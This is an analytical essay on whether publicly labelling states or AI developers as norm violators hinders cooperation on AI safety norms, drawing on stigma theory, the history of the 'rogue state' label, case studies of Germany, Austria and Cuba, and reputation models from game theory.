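# Whether labelling a state or developer a norm violator blocks cooperation on AI safety norms

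## What a norm-violator label is and whose cooperation it may affect

Governments and campaigners often respond to a broken norm by naming whoever broke it. The United States has called Iran, Libya and North Korea "rogue states", and watchdog groups publish scorecards that grade companies on how safely they develop artificial intelligence (AI). A label is a public statement that an actor is a norm violator, as distinct from a finding that one particular act broke a norm. Labels might help cooperation on AI safety by shaming the violator into complying and showing others what the norm requires. They might also hinder it by making the violator more defiant or by making it politically harder for others to talk to the violator.

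An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about how to develop or use AI safely. The norms at stake are mostly modest. Under them, a developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, publishes a safety framework (a document that sets out which risks it watches for and what it will do if they appear), and reports serious incidents to a government or to its peers. These norms require different amounts of cooperation. A company can publish a framework alone, but testing convinces outsiders only if someone outside the company sees the model or the results. Reporting an incident means admitting it to people who may later use the admission against the company. A norm-violator label would therefore probably do the most damage to incident reporting, though this is an inference and nobody has shown it.

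It is hard to tell whether labels block cooperation, partly because there are few cases involving AI, so most of the evidence comes from older disputes over terrorism and nuclear weapons. Labels are also usually applied to actors who were already behaving badly, so if those actors cooperate poorly afterwards, the label may have had nothing to do with it.

### Label, stigma, shaming and sanction

In *Conceptualizing Stigma*, the sociologists Link and Phelan (2001) preferred the word "label" to "mark" or "attribute" because a label is something other people attach, not something in the person. The word also leaves open whether the label is accurate. Their example is women once labelled witches.

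Stigma is a good deal more than a label. On Link and Phelan's definition it exists when four things occur together:

1. People single out a difference and label it.
2. They tie the label to a stereotype, that is, to a set of undesirable traits.
3. They separate "us" from "them".
4. The labelled party loses status and meets discrimination, and ends up with worse outcomes.

A 1987 experiment by Link and co-workers suggests that a label's effect depends largely on the stereotype attached to it. Respondents read a short description of a person, who was randomly described as either a former mental patient or a former back-pain patient. Respondents who believed that mental patients in general are dangerous tended to reject the former mental patient, but this belief made no difference when the description mentioned back pain instead.

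All four components also depend on power. Link and Phelan imagine patients on a psychiatric ward who call certain clinicians "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, joke about them and avoid them. All four components are present on a small scale, but the clinicians do not become a stigmatised group because the patients lack the power to impose serious consequences on them. A small advocacy group that denounces a large AI company may be in much the same position, at least until customers, investors or governments take up its accusation.

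Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, extended this scheme from people to states. Her example of a label that falls short of stigma is the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt observers perceive them to be. The index labels countries and even affects how much development aid they get, but she argues that full stigmatisation involves loss of status and discrimination. The distinction is not sharp, because getting less aid looks rather like unequal treatment. Still, a low rank does not by itself stop a country from being accepted as a normal state.

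Shaming is public criticism that aims to make an actor change its conduct. It may label the actor or criticize only a single act. Adler-Nissen judges that denouncing South Africa as a pariah was arguably effective, but that the same treatment of Iran may only have helped entrench the regime.

A sanction is a material penalty, such as a trade ban or a refused loan, and it can remain in force after the label that accompanied it is dropped. On 19 June 2000 the State Department confirmed that it no longer called North Korea a "rogue state". According to the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (2000), a reporter then asked whether the United States still had to vote against World Bank and International Monetary Fund loans to the country. The spokesman, Richard Boucher, replied that it did, because North Korea was still on the official list of sponsors of terrorism.

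### The history of "rogue state"

"Rogue state" has the longest written record of any norm-violator label. Its forerunner in the 1970s was "pariah state", which some political scientists used for Israel, South Africa, Taiwan and South Korea, all of which were then seeking nuclear weapons. Saunders (2006) points out in *Setting Boundaries* that "pariah" described these states' predicament, and that no government had a policy of casting them out. Most of them were American allies.

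The tone changed in July 1985, when President Reagan (1985) called Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua "outlaw states" in a speech to the American Bar Association. He began with acts, saying that the Central Intelligence Agency had confirmed or found strong evidence of Iranian involvement in 57 terrorist attacks in 1983 alone. He then described the people running these governments as "misfits, loony tunes, and squalid criminals" and said what "civilized nations" must do about them. The speech thus combined a label, a stereotype and separation. Reagan's charge was terrorism, and the pursuit of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons became part of the definition only later.

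The term "rogue state" spread after the Cold War. Saunders found one use of it in the *Congressional Record* in 1987 and 77 in 1999. She reports Michael Klare's explanation that the Pentagon had lost the Soviet Union as a justification for its budget and needed a new class of threat. The timing fits that explanation. *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998), an analysis from MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, dates the doctrine's "golden age" from February 1991, when the Gulf War ended, to February 1998. In 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* of "backlash" and "outlaw" states, and listed Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Cuba.

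"Rogue states" became "states of concern" at the June 2000 briefing. Boucher presented this as more a change of description than of policy, saying that the countries had evolved in different ways and one term no longer suited them all. When reporters pressed him on how many states of concern there were, he declined to give a number. The Bush administration went back to "rogue state", and in January 2002 President Bush called Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil". In June 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called China a "rogue actor", and a few months later President Erdoğan of Turkey called Armenia a "rogue state".

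The list of rogue states was never fully settled. In *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, a Brookings Institution commentary, O'Sullivan (2000) wrote that no objective criteria had ever defined the term, and named the same five countries as Lake. The Mail & Guardian's *USA Drops "Rogue State" Classification* (2000) listed seven, adding Sudan and Syria. The Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive, Claims Author of New Book* reports the argument of Robert Litwak, a former National Security Council official, that Washington had left out Syria and Pakistan because it needed them, and had included Cuba to please Cuban-American voters.

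Caprioli and Trumbore (2005), in *Rhetoric versus Reality*, tested statistically whether rogue states behaved as the stereotype predicted in conflicts with other states. Their group included the states that policymakers had consistently described as rogues since 1980, along with others that met the supposed criteria. The group was no more likely than other states to become involved in a militarised dispute, to initiate military action or to use force first.

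That is evidence against the stereotype of the reckless aggressor, but weaker evidence against the label. American officials complained mostly about terrorism and weapons, and a government can fund terrorists or work on a bomb for years without sending troops across a border. A group result can also hide exceptions such as Iraq, which invaded Kuwait in 1990, and containment may have restrained some of the others. Much also depends on which norms the definition includes. Caprioli and Trumbore (2006), in *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001*, proposed a definition based on human rights, under which several American allies might have counted as rogues.

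### Whose cooperation, and what counts as cooperation

A norm-violator label could most obviously affect its target, which can accept the judgement and reform, deny the charge, or accuse the accuser in return. Reagan's speech drew counter-accusations within a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan 'Worst Terrorist'--Castro* (1985) reported that Libyan and Nicaraguan officials had called their countries victims of American terrorism, while Fidel Castro had called Reagan the "worst terrorist". When Washington stopped using the term "rogue state" fifteen years later, Libya welcomed the news, so its government evidently cared about the term. Neither reaction is strong evidence of what these governments would have agreed to in negotiations.

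A label also affects the labeller, and practitioners' complaints about this effect are more specific. Litwak argued that once Washington had called a country a rogue, any strategy except containment and isolation became very hard to defend at home, and that this had limited American efforts to deal with North Korea and Iran. O'Sullivan similarly argued that the word implied a country was beyond rehabilitation, which left punishment as the only consistent policy. She proposed calling certain behaviour "rogue" instead of certain regimes, and stating at the outset what a country must do for sanctions to end.

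Other analysts have valued the quality that worried her. The Washington Institute's *Classifying Evil*, written in defence of the Bush administration's vocabulary, argues that such terms help to mobilise democratic publics against dangerous states. Both sides could be right, since a public mobilised against a country may oppose a deal with it. Ghosn and Bayram's *The Cost of Dehumanization* (2025) reports a similar effect from a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans, who were more likely to oppose cooperating with an adversary after politicians had described it in dehumanising images. Such images are harsher than the word "violator", so the result applies only partly to milder labels.

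The label also did not always stop Washington from engaging with the states it labelled. In 1994, the year of Lake's article, the United States signed the Agreed Framework with North Korea, under which the North was to give up its nuclear weapons programme in steps. O'Sullivan treats North Korea as the main exception to a decade in which Washington punished such states.

Third parties, who must decide whether to deal with the target, often declined to follow the American lead. Saunders quotes a former French ambassador who wrote in 1995 that the notion of a rogue state had no equivalent in French political vocabulary. European governments went on trading with Iran. In 1996 Congress tried to compel cooperation by passing two laws that allowed sanctions against foreign companies investing in Cuba, Iran or Libya. A trade dispute with the European Union followed, and Clinton eventually waived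 the penalties. By then the label had damaged cooperation between the United States and its allies. In O'Sullivan's account, the allies took the rhetoric as a sign that Washington preferred punishment. She acknowledges that American blacklisting sometimes led to wider condemnation, mainly where other countries had imposed their own sanctions.

Saunders explains the European refusal by arguing that a powerful state can put an idea on everyone's agenda without getting everyone to share it. Adler-Nissen adds that where states disagree about what conduct is normal, an attempt to stigmatise can rebound and make the accuser look like the deviant. This is a real risk for AI safety norms, which are new and which not all governments interpret the same way. But she also argues that onlookers learn from stigma what a norm means and how far it extends, and this clarification is needed more when a norm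 is new. A label could therefore damage relations with its target and still strengthen the norm among everyone else.

"Cooperation" can also mean holding talks, signing a commitment or complying with it, and a label could affect one of these without affecting the others. By 2000, North Korea had been holding missile talks with Washington and had signed the Agreed Framework. It was observing a moratorium on long-range missile tests but, in O'Sullivan's judgement, was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Whether the label had blocked cooperation depends on which of these one counts. The same distinctions apply to AI. The United States and China can hold talks on AI without producing a text, and a developer can sign a pledge to test its models and then skip the tests.

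### The selection effect

Suppose that ten of twenty AI developers report serious incidents to one another and ten do not. A watchdog publicly names eight companies as violators, seven that do not report and, by mistake, one that does. A year later, no company has changed its behaviour. One in eight of the labelled companies reports incidents, compared with nine in twelve of the others. The label had no effect in this example, but anyone who compared the two groups would conclude that it had greatly reduced cooperation.

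The actors who cooperate least are the most likely to be labelled norm violators. An experimenter can avoid this selection effect by assigning labels at random, as Link and his co-workers did with the back-pain patients, but nobody can do that with real countries or companies.

If Litwak is right about Syria and Pakistan, Washington withheld the "rogue" label from states whose help it wanted, so these states avoided the label because they cooperated. A researcher who compares rogues with non-rogues would then find the non-rogues more cooperative even if the label had no effect.

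The same bias arises when a label is removed. Boucher justified dropping the word "rogue" in June 2000 by saying that Iran had already become more democratic internally and that Libya had already distanced itself somewhat from certain terrorist groups. The easing of sanctions on North Korea took effect the same day, but Clinton had announced that decision the previous September, during the missile talks. A reporter asked whether the department had dropped "rogue" because it hoped for a better chance of engaging these countries. Boucher said no and explained that the category had outlived its usefulness.

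## Sociological theory and how stigmatised states respond

The selection effect makes it hard to measure what a label does to its target, so it helps to have a theory of what to expect. Sociologists studied the effects of labels for decades before anyone applied their ideas to states. They mostly studied marginalised people, such as cannabis smokers, former prisoners and psychiatric patients. Some concluded that calling people deviant makes them behave worse, and others that it helps everyone else to behave better.

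### Two predictions

In *Outsiders* (1963), Howard Becker argued that social groups create deviance by making rules, applying them to particular people and labelling those people as outsiders, so deviance is not a quality of the act itself. Smetana and Onderco (2019), in *Bringing the outsiders in*, apply this work to states and highlight Becker's remark that a deviant label tends to become a "master status", which overshadows everything else about the person. For example, a neighbour who once went to prison becomes "the ex-convict", even if he is also a carpenter and a father.

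In 1951 Edwin Lemert described how a label might produce the conduct it condemns. Many people break a rule at some point, for all sorts of reasons, without thinking of themselves as rule-breakers. Lemert called this primary deviance. Secondary deviance follows when others punish or avoid the offender and he adapts by taking on the role they have given him. A man who cannot find honest work because of a conviction has more reason to steal, and probably knows more thieves. The same could happen to a state. If a government expects other countries to refuse it loans and visits no matter what it does, it has little to gain by complying and may look for friends among other outcast states.

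Émile Durkheim took a much more positive view in 1895, arguing that crime is a normal part of any healthy society because condemning it gives people an occasion to reaffirm the rules they share. Kai Erikson added in 1966 that each time a community censures a deviant act, it restates where its boundaries lie. Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963) belongs to the same tradition. Goffman noted that some norms are ideals that almost everyone eventually fails to meet. Who is labelled a violator of these norms then depends partly on whom others single out.

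Lemert's prediction is about the target and Durkheim's is mainly about the onlookers, so the two conflict in practice only when a norm needs the target's help. A law against theft can work well even if thieves despise it. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a norm that they tell one another about serious incidents would lose much of its value if one stopped taking part, however clear the norm had become to the rest. None of this sociology is about AI, and the comparison with theft is only an inference from the small number of leading developers.

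### Shaming that readmits and shaming that casts out

In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), the criminologist John Braithwaite distinguished two kinds of shaming. Reintegrative shaming condemns the act but still treats the offender as a member of the community, and it ends with a gesture of forgiveness. Stigmatising shaming treats the offender as a bad person and never ends. Braithwaite predicted that reintegrative shaming would reduce reoffending and that stigmatising shaming would increase it, because outcasts seek one another's company, where nobody thinks the offence disgraceful. One of his models was the family, in which parents can be furious about what a child has done without the child doubting that he still belongs.

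O'Sullivan's proposal to condemn "rogue" behaviour instead of regimes is close to reintegrative shaming for states. It is unclear whether this would work as well for states. A family can readmit a child because the child wants to belong, but a government may have no such attachment to the countries that condemn it. Goffman's work gives another reason for doubt, because an identity can remain "spoiled" after the conduct has changed.

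Towns and Rumelili (2017), in *Taking the Pressure*, reach a similar view by looking at how norms rank states. Every state can in principle meet an absolute standard, so a poorly rated state has a reason to try. Under a relative standard, one state can rise only when another falls, so a state with no real chance of beating the others has more reason to reject the ranking or propose a different one. Towns and Rumelili also expect more resistance when a norm sorts states into distinct kinds, some defined as deviant, than when it places similar states along one scale. They leave these claims for later work to test. If they are right, AI developers will probably resent a fixed list of safety requirements less than a league table, and a scale of grades less than a list of violators.

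### Strategies and conditions

Labelling theory can make the target sound rather passive, as if the label simply did its work. Adler-Nissen argues that stigmatised states cope actively, and that how they cope affects the norm as well as the state. To two responses that Goffman had described, recognition and counter-stigmatisation, she adds rejection:

- **Stigma recognition:** the target accepts the judgement and changes in order to be readmitted.
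- **Stigma rejection:** the target accepts the norm but denies having broken it.
- **Counter-stigmatisation:** the target wears the label with pride and turns the accusation on the labeller.

A state can combine these strategies or move between them, often because people at home disagree about whether there is anything to be ashamed of.

She says the choice is affected by how far the target shares the norm behind the stigma and by the target's resources. A state that shares the norm and accepts the labeller's moral authority should want to be readmitted or at least to pass as normal, while a state that does not share it is more likely to seek solidarity with other outcasts. A country recovering from civil war, such as Sierra Leone, may see adopting international norms as necessary for economic recovery, whereas a very powerful state may feel able to ignore the criticism. Counter-stigmatisation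 also requires some economic strength or allies.

Smetana and Onderco help to explain why a stigmatised state's choice of strategy matters for the norm. A state that denies having broken a rule, as Iran did over its nuclear programme, concedes that the rule is valid, and the argument that follows may make the rule more precise. A state can also attack the rule itself. India has long rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair because it divides states into two unequal classes, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. It faced sanctions, no other states followed its lead, and it later tried to join the supplier groups it had denounced as cartels. Smetana and Onderco conclude that such a challenge has limits when institutions back a norm as deeply as they back non-proliferation. Few AI safety norms have that kind of backing, so an open challenge from a major state could harm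 them more.

A third defence is to admit the breach and appeal to a more important norm. States that favour humanitarian intervention, for example, may hold that human rights outrank sovereignty. An AI developer that skipped a safety test could plead national security, and its critics would then have to argue about whether national security should come first as well as about the test.

### West Germany and recognition

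Few states have been as stigmatised as Germany was in 1945. General Eisenhower's policy of "nonfraternization" discouraged Allied soldiers from friendly contact with Germans, and until June of that year it forbade them even to speak to German children. Yet West Germany became a founding member of the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and joined NATO in 1955. After unification, Germany gave up the Deutschmark for a common European currency, and in 1999 it took part in NATO's operation in Kosovo.

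Adler-Nissen attributes Germany's rehabilitation to the way Germans accepted the stigma and embraced international cooperation. By 2007 Germany and Poland had almost reversed roles. When Poland's prime minister argued at a European Union (EU) summit that his country would have more votes if the Nazis had not killed so many Poles, Denmark's prime minister accused the Poles of living in the past.

However, the dates fit this explanation badly. By her own account, the early post-war elite treated Nazism as an aberration and avoided discussing its crimes, and the Nazi past became a serious political issue only in the 1980s. By then West Germany had been in NATO for at least 25 years. She also thinks the stigma would probably have lasted longer if the Cold War had not given the Western Allies a new enemy. The Allies seem to have readmitted West Germany largely because they needed it, and most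 of the public reckoning apparently came afterwards.

Recognition may still explain why the cooperation deepened, and why other Europeans, who had feared a united Germany, came to accept German soldiers abroad. Adler-Nissen contrasts Germany with Japan, whose military rebuilding has caused more alarm. She suggests this is because Japan had less public debate about its past and because it had no equivalent of the European institutions that anchored West Germany. The second reason is relevant to Braithwaite's theory because Japan, unlike West Germany, had no community to rejoin.

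A smaller German episode fits the theory better. Smetana and Onderco mention that German export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses were lax until a series of scandals over nuclear supplies, and that Germany soon became a champion of strict controls. The criticism concerned a specific problem that Germany could fix.

### Austria and rejection

In early 2000 the Austrian People's Party formed a government with the far-right Freedom Party, whose leader, Jörg Haider, had praised Hitler's employment policies and called veterans of the Waffen-SS decent men. The other fourteen EU members stopped bilateral contacts with the Austrian government, withheld support from Austrian candidates for international posts, and boycotted military exercises, cultural exchanges and even school trips. At a summit in Portugal the leaders skipped the usual group photograph because some, including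 President Chirac of France, did not want to stand next to the Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel.

Austria's government never disputed that European democracies should reject extremism, but it denied that Austria had failed to do so. It had some good arguments. Far-right parties like the one in its government existed across Europe, and Austrians had elected this one freely. The fourteen other EU states were also reacting more to who was in the government than to anything it had done in office, so Austria could hardly comply without changing its government. Part of their purpose was to discourage far-right parties in their own countries, which had little to do with Austria's conduct.

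The measures stopped less cooperation than the gestures suggest. The European Commission declined to cut working relations unless Austria breached the EU treaties, so the fourteen had to act outside the treaties, and the EU's work continued. Most of the threat to cooperation came from Austria's response. Schüssel said he would veto the admission of new members until the measures ended. The countries waiting to join, which had played no part in the dispute, stood to lose the most.

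Smaller members such as Denmark began to sympathise with Austria, and the fourteen looked for a way to end the measures. They appointed three "wise men", led by the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, to report on Austria's commitment to European values. The three voiced grave concern about the Freedom Party but found that Austria respected those values. They also found that the measures had offended Austrian voters and strengthened the party. They nonetheless called the measures effective and said they could end, which Adler-Nissen considers a thinly disguised diplomatic fiction. The fourteen lifted them in September 2000, after seven months, with the Freedom Party still in office.

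In the long run, the episode gives a little support to both sociological predictions. As Lemert's theory predicts, it ended Austrians' broad support for the EU, and Haider built closer links with Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Gaddafi's Libya. Adler-Nissen adds that the label may have consolidated the conduct it condemned, since two far-right parties won a third of the seats in parliament in 2008. This is weak evidence, because that election came eight years after the episode, and the Freedom Party's share of the vote had fallen from about 27 per cent to 10 per cent in the 2002 election.

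The evidence here favours Durkheim's side. Governments wanted to avoid another improvised punishment, and the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 set out more clearly how the EU may respond when a member breaches its basic values. In 2012 the Commission began legal proceedings against Hungary over changes affecting its judges, central bank and data protection authority. In Adler-Nissen's view, the Austrian affair prepared the way for such measures. The norm thus became clearer partly because Austria had contested how others enforced it.

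### Cuba and counter-stigmatisation

The United States broke off relations with Cuba in January 1961. The following year it secured Cuba's expulsion from the Organization of American States (OAS) and imposed a full trade embargo. Cuba did not accept the norms behind these measures, and for thirty years it did not need to, because the Soviet Union subsidised its economy. Cuba sent troops to Angola and supported left-wing governments across Africa.

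The attempt to isolate Cuba went worse after the Soviet Union collapsed, although the collapse should have made Cuba's position much weaker. The Cuban economy shrank considerably, and Washington tightened the embargo in 1992 and again in 1996. President Clinton sent envoys to Mexico City, Ottawa and Brussels to win support for the 1996 law, but they failed. Canada, Mexico and the EU passed laws forbidding their own citizens to comply with the embargo. In 2009 the United Nations General Assembly condemned the embargo for the eighteenth year running, by 187 votes to 3.

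Cuba's leaders displayed their defiance publicly. In December 2004 the American mission in Havana put up Christmas lights around a neon "75", the number of dissidents Cuba had arrested the year before. The Cuban government replied with billboards outside the mission that showed American soldiers abusing Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib, above the slogan "Fascists Made In USA".

Cuba's cooperation with the United States almost disappeared, but its cooperation with other countries grew: Venezuela supplied oil in return for doctors and teachers, Cuba took over the leadership of the Non-Aligned Movement in 2006, and the Rio Group of Latin American states admitted it in 2008. Some of this new cooperation undermined other norms, as when Cuba refused to declare Iran in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When the OAS, with American agreement, opened the way for Cuba's return in June 2009, Cuba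 had already said that it did not want to come back, which suggests that pride can block cooperation even after the labeller has given way.

Adler-Nissen concludes that the United States had made itself the transgressor. The votes support a narrower claim, because a government could oppose American policy while disapproving of how Cuba treated its dissidents. Canada's foreign minister, for example, objected to the American Congress telling other countries how to treat a third one. It is also too early to call Cuba the winner, as her article nearly does. The two countries restored diplomatic relations in 2015, but the embargo remained, and in 2021 the United States put Cuba back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

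### Accepting the norm and refusing the messenger

A target might share a norm and still deny the labeller's right to enforce it. Zarakol (2014), in *What made the modern world hang together*, argues that this is common among non-Western states. A government can believe that the conduct is wrong and still outwardly refuse to comply, because it is acutely aware of where the norm came from. She traces this to the colonial past, when European states judged others by their own standard of civilisation. In earlier work she had shown that elites in Turkey, Japan and Russia came to believe, after defeats by the West, that their countries were backward. Such people do not need persuading that the norm is good, and another lecture from the same source may only make compliance more humiliating.

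If Zarakol is right, a refusal is weak evidence of what the target thinks of the norm. For example, a Chinese official who dismisses an American accusation about AI may not be dismissing safety testing. The practical advice would be to change the messenger, perhaps to a neutral body or a country with no history of dominating the target. Her argument is hard to test, though, because a government that secretly accepts a norm and one that simply finds it inconvenient can respond the same way in public. Better evidence would be whether the government follows the norm when somebody else proposes it.

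*Stigmatisation in International Relations* (Rogstad, 2019), a study of Russia and the West from 1991 to 2016, adds a fourth strategy, stigma evasion. Evading a charge ordinarily means neither admitting nor contesting it. Towns and Rumelili describe one way to do this, in which a state appears to follow a norm while avoiding any burdensome change. Outsiders could easily mistake this for recognition. An AI developer might respond to criticism by publishing a safety framework and changing nothing else.

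Russia also shows that the strategies describe responses to particular accusations better than they describe whole states. Rogstad finds both rejection and counter-stigmatisation in Russia's replies to criticism of its democracy. Russia broadly accepted the norm of capitalism but rejected direct criticism. A state that is defiant about one norm may therefore be open to persuasion about another.

Another response is to shift the stigma onto someone else. *Status Hierarchies and Stigma Shifting in International Relations* describes how Japan, criticised over its colonial past and its nuclear disaster, claimed superiority over China and Korea in those same areas. A developer could similarly point to a rival with worse safety practices. This leaves the norm intact and may reinforce it, but it doesn't improve the developer's own conduct, and it gives the rival a grievance.

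After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western governments imposed sanctions and suspended it from the G8. Russia denied having broken any norm and banned food imports from the countries that had punished it. In 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. Rogstad (2022), in *When Stigmatization Fails*, argues that stigma failed mainly because there was too little of it. The West could not hold together a committed group of condemning states, and the losses it imposed on Russia were too small. Russia's counter-stigmatisation also mattered to some extent. The sociologist Brooke Harrington, writing after the invasion, thought that stigma was working at last and that the new sanctions had destabilised President Putin's authority, but he was still in office three years later.

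Rogstad's explanation may be correct, but it is suspiciously easy to apply to any failure, because one can always say that the stigma should have been stronger. Lemert's followers can say of the same failure that the stigma should have been weaker. Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing how Russia would have behaved under milder or harsher treatment, and a single case cannot show that.

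### How far the cases test the theory

Adler-Nissen says she chose her three states because each one's way of coping roughly matched one of the strategies. Their fit with the typology is therefore not evidence for it, and the three cases cannot show how common each response is among labelled states. She also worked from public sources and did not claim to know what leaders privately believed.

A fair test would measure her two conditions first and then predict the response. Germany and Austria, two of her own cases, both belonged to the European community of values, so the first condition does not distinguish them. Resources do not explain the difference either, since Austria, the smaller and weaker state, was the one that defied its critics. There seems to be a third condition, which is whether the state's own public finds the accusation credible. In 1943 the Allies themselves had called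 Austria the first victim of Hitler's aggression, and many Austrians still saw their country that way in 2000. However, this third condition is drawn from the same cases it is meant to explain.

The theory does better at showing that backlash is possible. Rochelle Terman, a political scientist who studies human rights, says in Review of Democracy's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2024) that shaming often fails to produce compliance and can make abuses worse. The Austrian and Cuban cases show some of the ways a label can go wrong, but not how often this happens.

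All three cases also fit a simpler explanation, that cooperation recovered when the labeller needed the target. The Western Allies wanted West Germany on their side against the Soviet Union. The EU needed Austria's consent to admit new members. The United States could manage without Cuba, and kept its embargo for decades. If this explanation is right, a label should do the least lasting damage between parties that cannot reach their goals without each other, which may describe the United States and China on some AI risks. But this explanation, too, was fitted to three cases after the fact.

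## Models of reputation, exclusion and repair

A small calculation illustrates the idea that cooperation recovers when the labeller needs the target, and distinguishes cases where a label stops a deal from cases where it makes no difference. The numbers are hypothetical.

### The engagement threshold

Suppose a government is considering a joint testing programme with a foreign AI developer. The government gains G if the developer complies with the agreement and loses L if the developer cheats. If p is the probability of compliance, the government's expected gain from joining is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L).

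Suppose a government gains G = 4 from a deal if the developer complies and loses L = 6 if it doesn't. The government then expects a gain only if it puts the chance of compliance above 0.6. At 0.7, it expects to gain 1 and goes ahead. If an ally then publicly calls the developer a norm violator and the government's estimate drops to 0.5, it expects to lose 1, so the label has blocked the deal. A drop of the same size from 0.9 to 0.7 would not have changed the decision, because the government would still have gone ahead, and nor would a drop from 0.5 to 0.3, because it would have refused anyway.

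Verification can make the deal worth accepting despite the label. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to cut L from 6 to 2, the threshold falls to 0.33 and the government should go ahead even at 0.5. This is one argument for the verification clauses in some proposed AI agreements. A greater need for the deal has a similar effect. If G were 9 instead of 4, the threshold would be 0.4, and the government should go ahead at 0.5 even without inspectors. The Western Allies may have been in roughly this position with West Germany.

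A label can also lead voters or allies to punish the government for dealing with the developer, however well the developer behaves. If this penalty is K, the threshold becomes (L + K)/(G + L). With verification in place and K = 2, the threshold rises from 0.33 back to 0.67, and the label blocks the deal after all. Better inspection of the developer reduces K only if the results also persuade the voters and allies. Litwak's complaint that the word "rogue" made engagement hard to defend at home was mostly about this penalty.

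### Rating those who deal with the target

Researchers who study indirect reciprocity have examined something very like K. In direct reciprocity, people help those who have helped them, while in indirect reciprocity they help those with a good reputation, which depends on how a person has treated others.

The usual model is a donation game. Two players meet at random, and one, the donor, can give up some payoff so that the other gains more than the donor loses. Onlookers then rate the donor good or bad, and most players help only those they rate good. Over time, players copy the strategies of those with higher payoffs. Helping can survive if players gain more from having a good reputation than they give up to earn it.

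The difficulty is how to rate a donor whose partner is already in bad standing. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, compare four rules. Under all of them, helping a good partner earns a good rating and refusing one earns a bad rating. They differ over bad partners:

| Rule | Donor helps a partner in bad standing | Donor refuses a partner in bad standing |
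|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Under image scoring, reputation depends only on the act, so a donor who refuses to help a cheat gets a bad reputation. Others then refuse to help that donor and get bad reputations too, until nobody has a good one. Uchida and Sasaki (2013) explain this problem in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*.

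Under stern judging, a third party that deals with the target becomes a violator itself. If a testing institute in a neutral country agreed to examine a labelled developer's models, its other partners should rate it bad and stop working with it. Under simple standing, the institute could accept or decline the work and keep its good reputation. The 1996 American laws against foreign companies that invested in Cuba, Iran or Libya resembled stern judging, while the position of the European governments that objected was closer to simple standing.

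When everybody agrees on who is good and who is bad, stern judging produces more cooperation than simple standing, although it is the harsher rule. In a simulated population of 100, where help was worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up, Pires and colleagues found cooperation of about 96 per cent under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning. Stern judging gives everyone a reason to refuse to help cheats and lets those who refuse keep their good reputation. Under shunning, anyone who meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever they do.

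But stern judging in this model is far more forgiving than most real labels. A player's rating depends only on the latest action that others saw, so a cheat who helps one good partner is rated good again. The model pairs players at random, so even those with a bad reputation keep getting chances to behave well. Real exclusion often removes those chances. For example, a developer that its peers have shut out of an incident-sharing group cannot show that it would now share incidents.

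### One mistaken label

Suppose five developers, A to E, all use stern judging and all have good reputations. Then an evaluator's error makes B look like a cheat.

If the information is public, all five developers see the same wrong rating. Whoever meets B next refuses to help, and the others approve. B regains its good rating the first time it helps one of them. B loses a little help, but the mistake does no other damage. Uchida and Sasaki give the long-run share of good ratings in this public case as 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the chance that a donor fails to deliver help it meant to give. If ε is 1 per cent, about 99 per cent of players have a good rating.

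Now suppose that only A believes B cheated. When C helps B, A rates C bad for helping a cheat. A refuses to help B, so the other four, who consider B in good standing, rate A bad. C then refuses to help A, and everyone except A approves. A can end up rating all four of the others bad while they all rate A bad. After that neither side can recover, because each sees the other's refusals as unjustified.

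Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, calculated how often a group splits permanently if everyone sees every action and nobody makes another mistake. Under stern judging, the probability is 1/N for a group of N players. That is 2% for a group of fifty and 20% for a group of five, which is closer to the number of leading AI developers. Under simple standing, the group always recovers.

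A, who made the false accusation, ends up alone, rather than its target. Adler-Nissen argued that stigmatising can rebound on the accuser because states disagree about what conduct is normal. In this model it rebounds even though the players share the same norm and disagree only about a single fact.

Repeated mistakes are much worse. Uchida and Sasaki showed mathematically that stern judging eventually collapses if players ever misjudge what they see, or if some of them miss some of the games. Every player then rates every other player good with probability one half, so ratings carry no information. Two stern judges who disagree about one player will also disagree about anyone who helps or refuses to help that player, and nothing in the rule resolves their disagreements. In one simulation, 100 players started with good reputations, 99 per cent of them saw each game, and they misjudged 1 per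 cent of what they saw. After 5,000 games, or about fifty turns each as donor, their ratings had become disordered.

Pires and colleagues found the same reversal with rules extracted from 21 large language models. They asked each model to judge people who helped or refused others. The rule closest to stern judging, from Llama 3.3 70B, produced the most cooperation when reputations were public and almost none when they were private. A rule close to image scoring produced moderate cooperation in both cases.

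### Which rules survive

Hilbe and colleagues then let players change their strategies. They tested the "leading eight", rules that Ohtsuki and Iwasa had found could sustain cooperation when reputations are public. In each test, players could follow one of these rules, always help or never help. There were 50 players, and help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Onlookers saw nine actions in ten and misread 5 per cent of what they saw. Over the long run, players almost never used stern judging and used simple standing 0.5 per cent of the time. They used consistent standing, a less familiar rule, 89.1 per cent of the time.

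Simple standing failed, even though it always recovers from a single mistake, because it is too lenient towards players who never help anyone. Under this rule, these players gain a good reputation whenever they refuse to help one another. In a mixed population, players who followed simple standing rated 31 per cent of them good.

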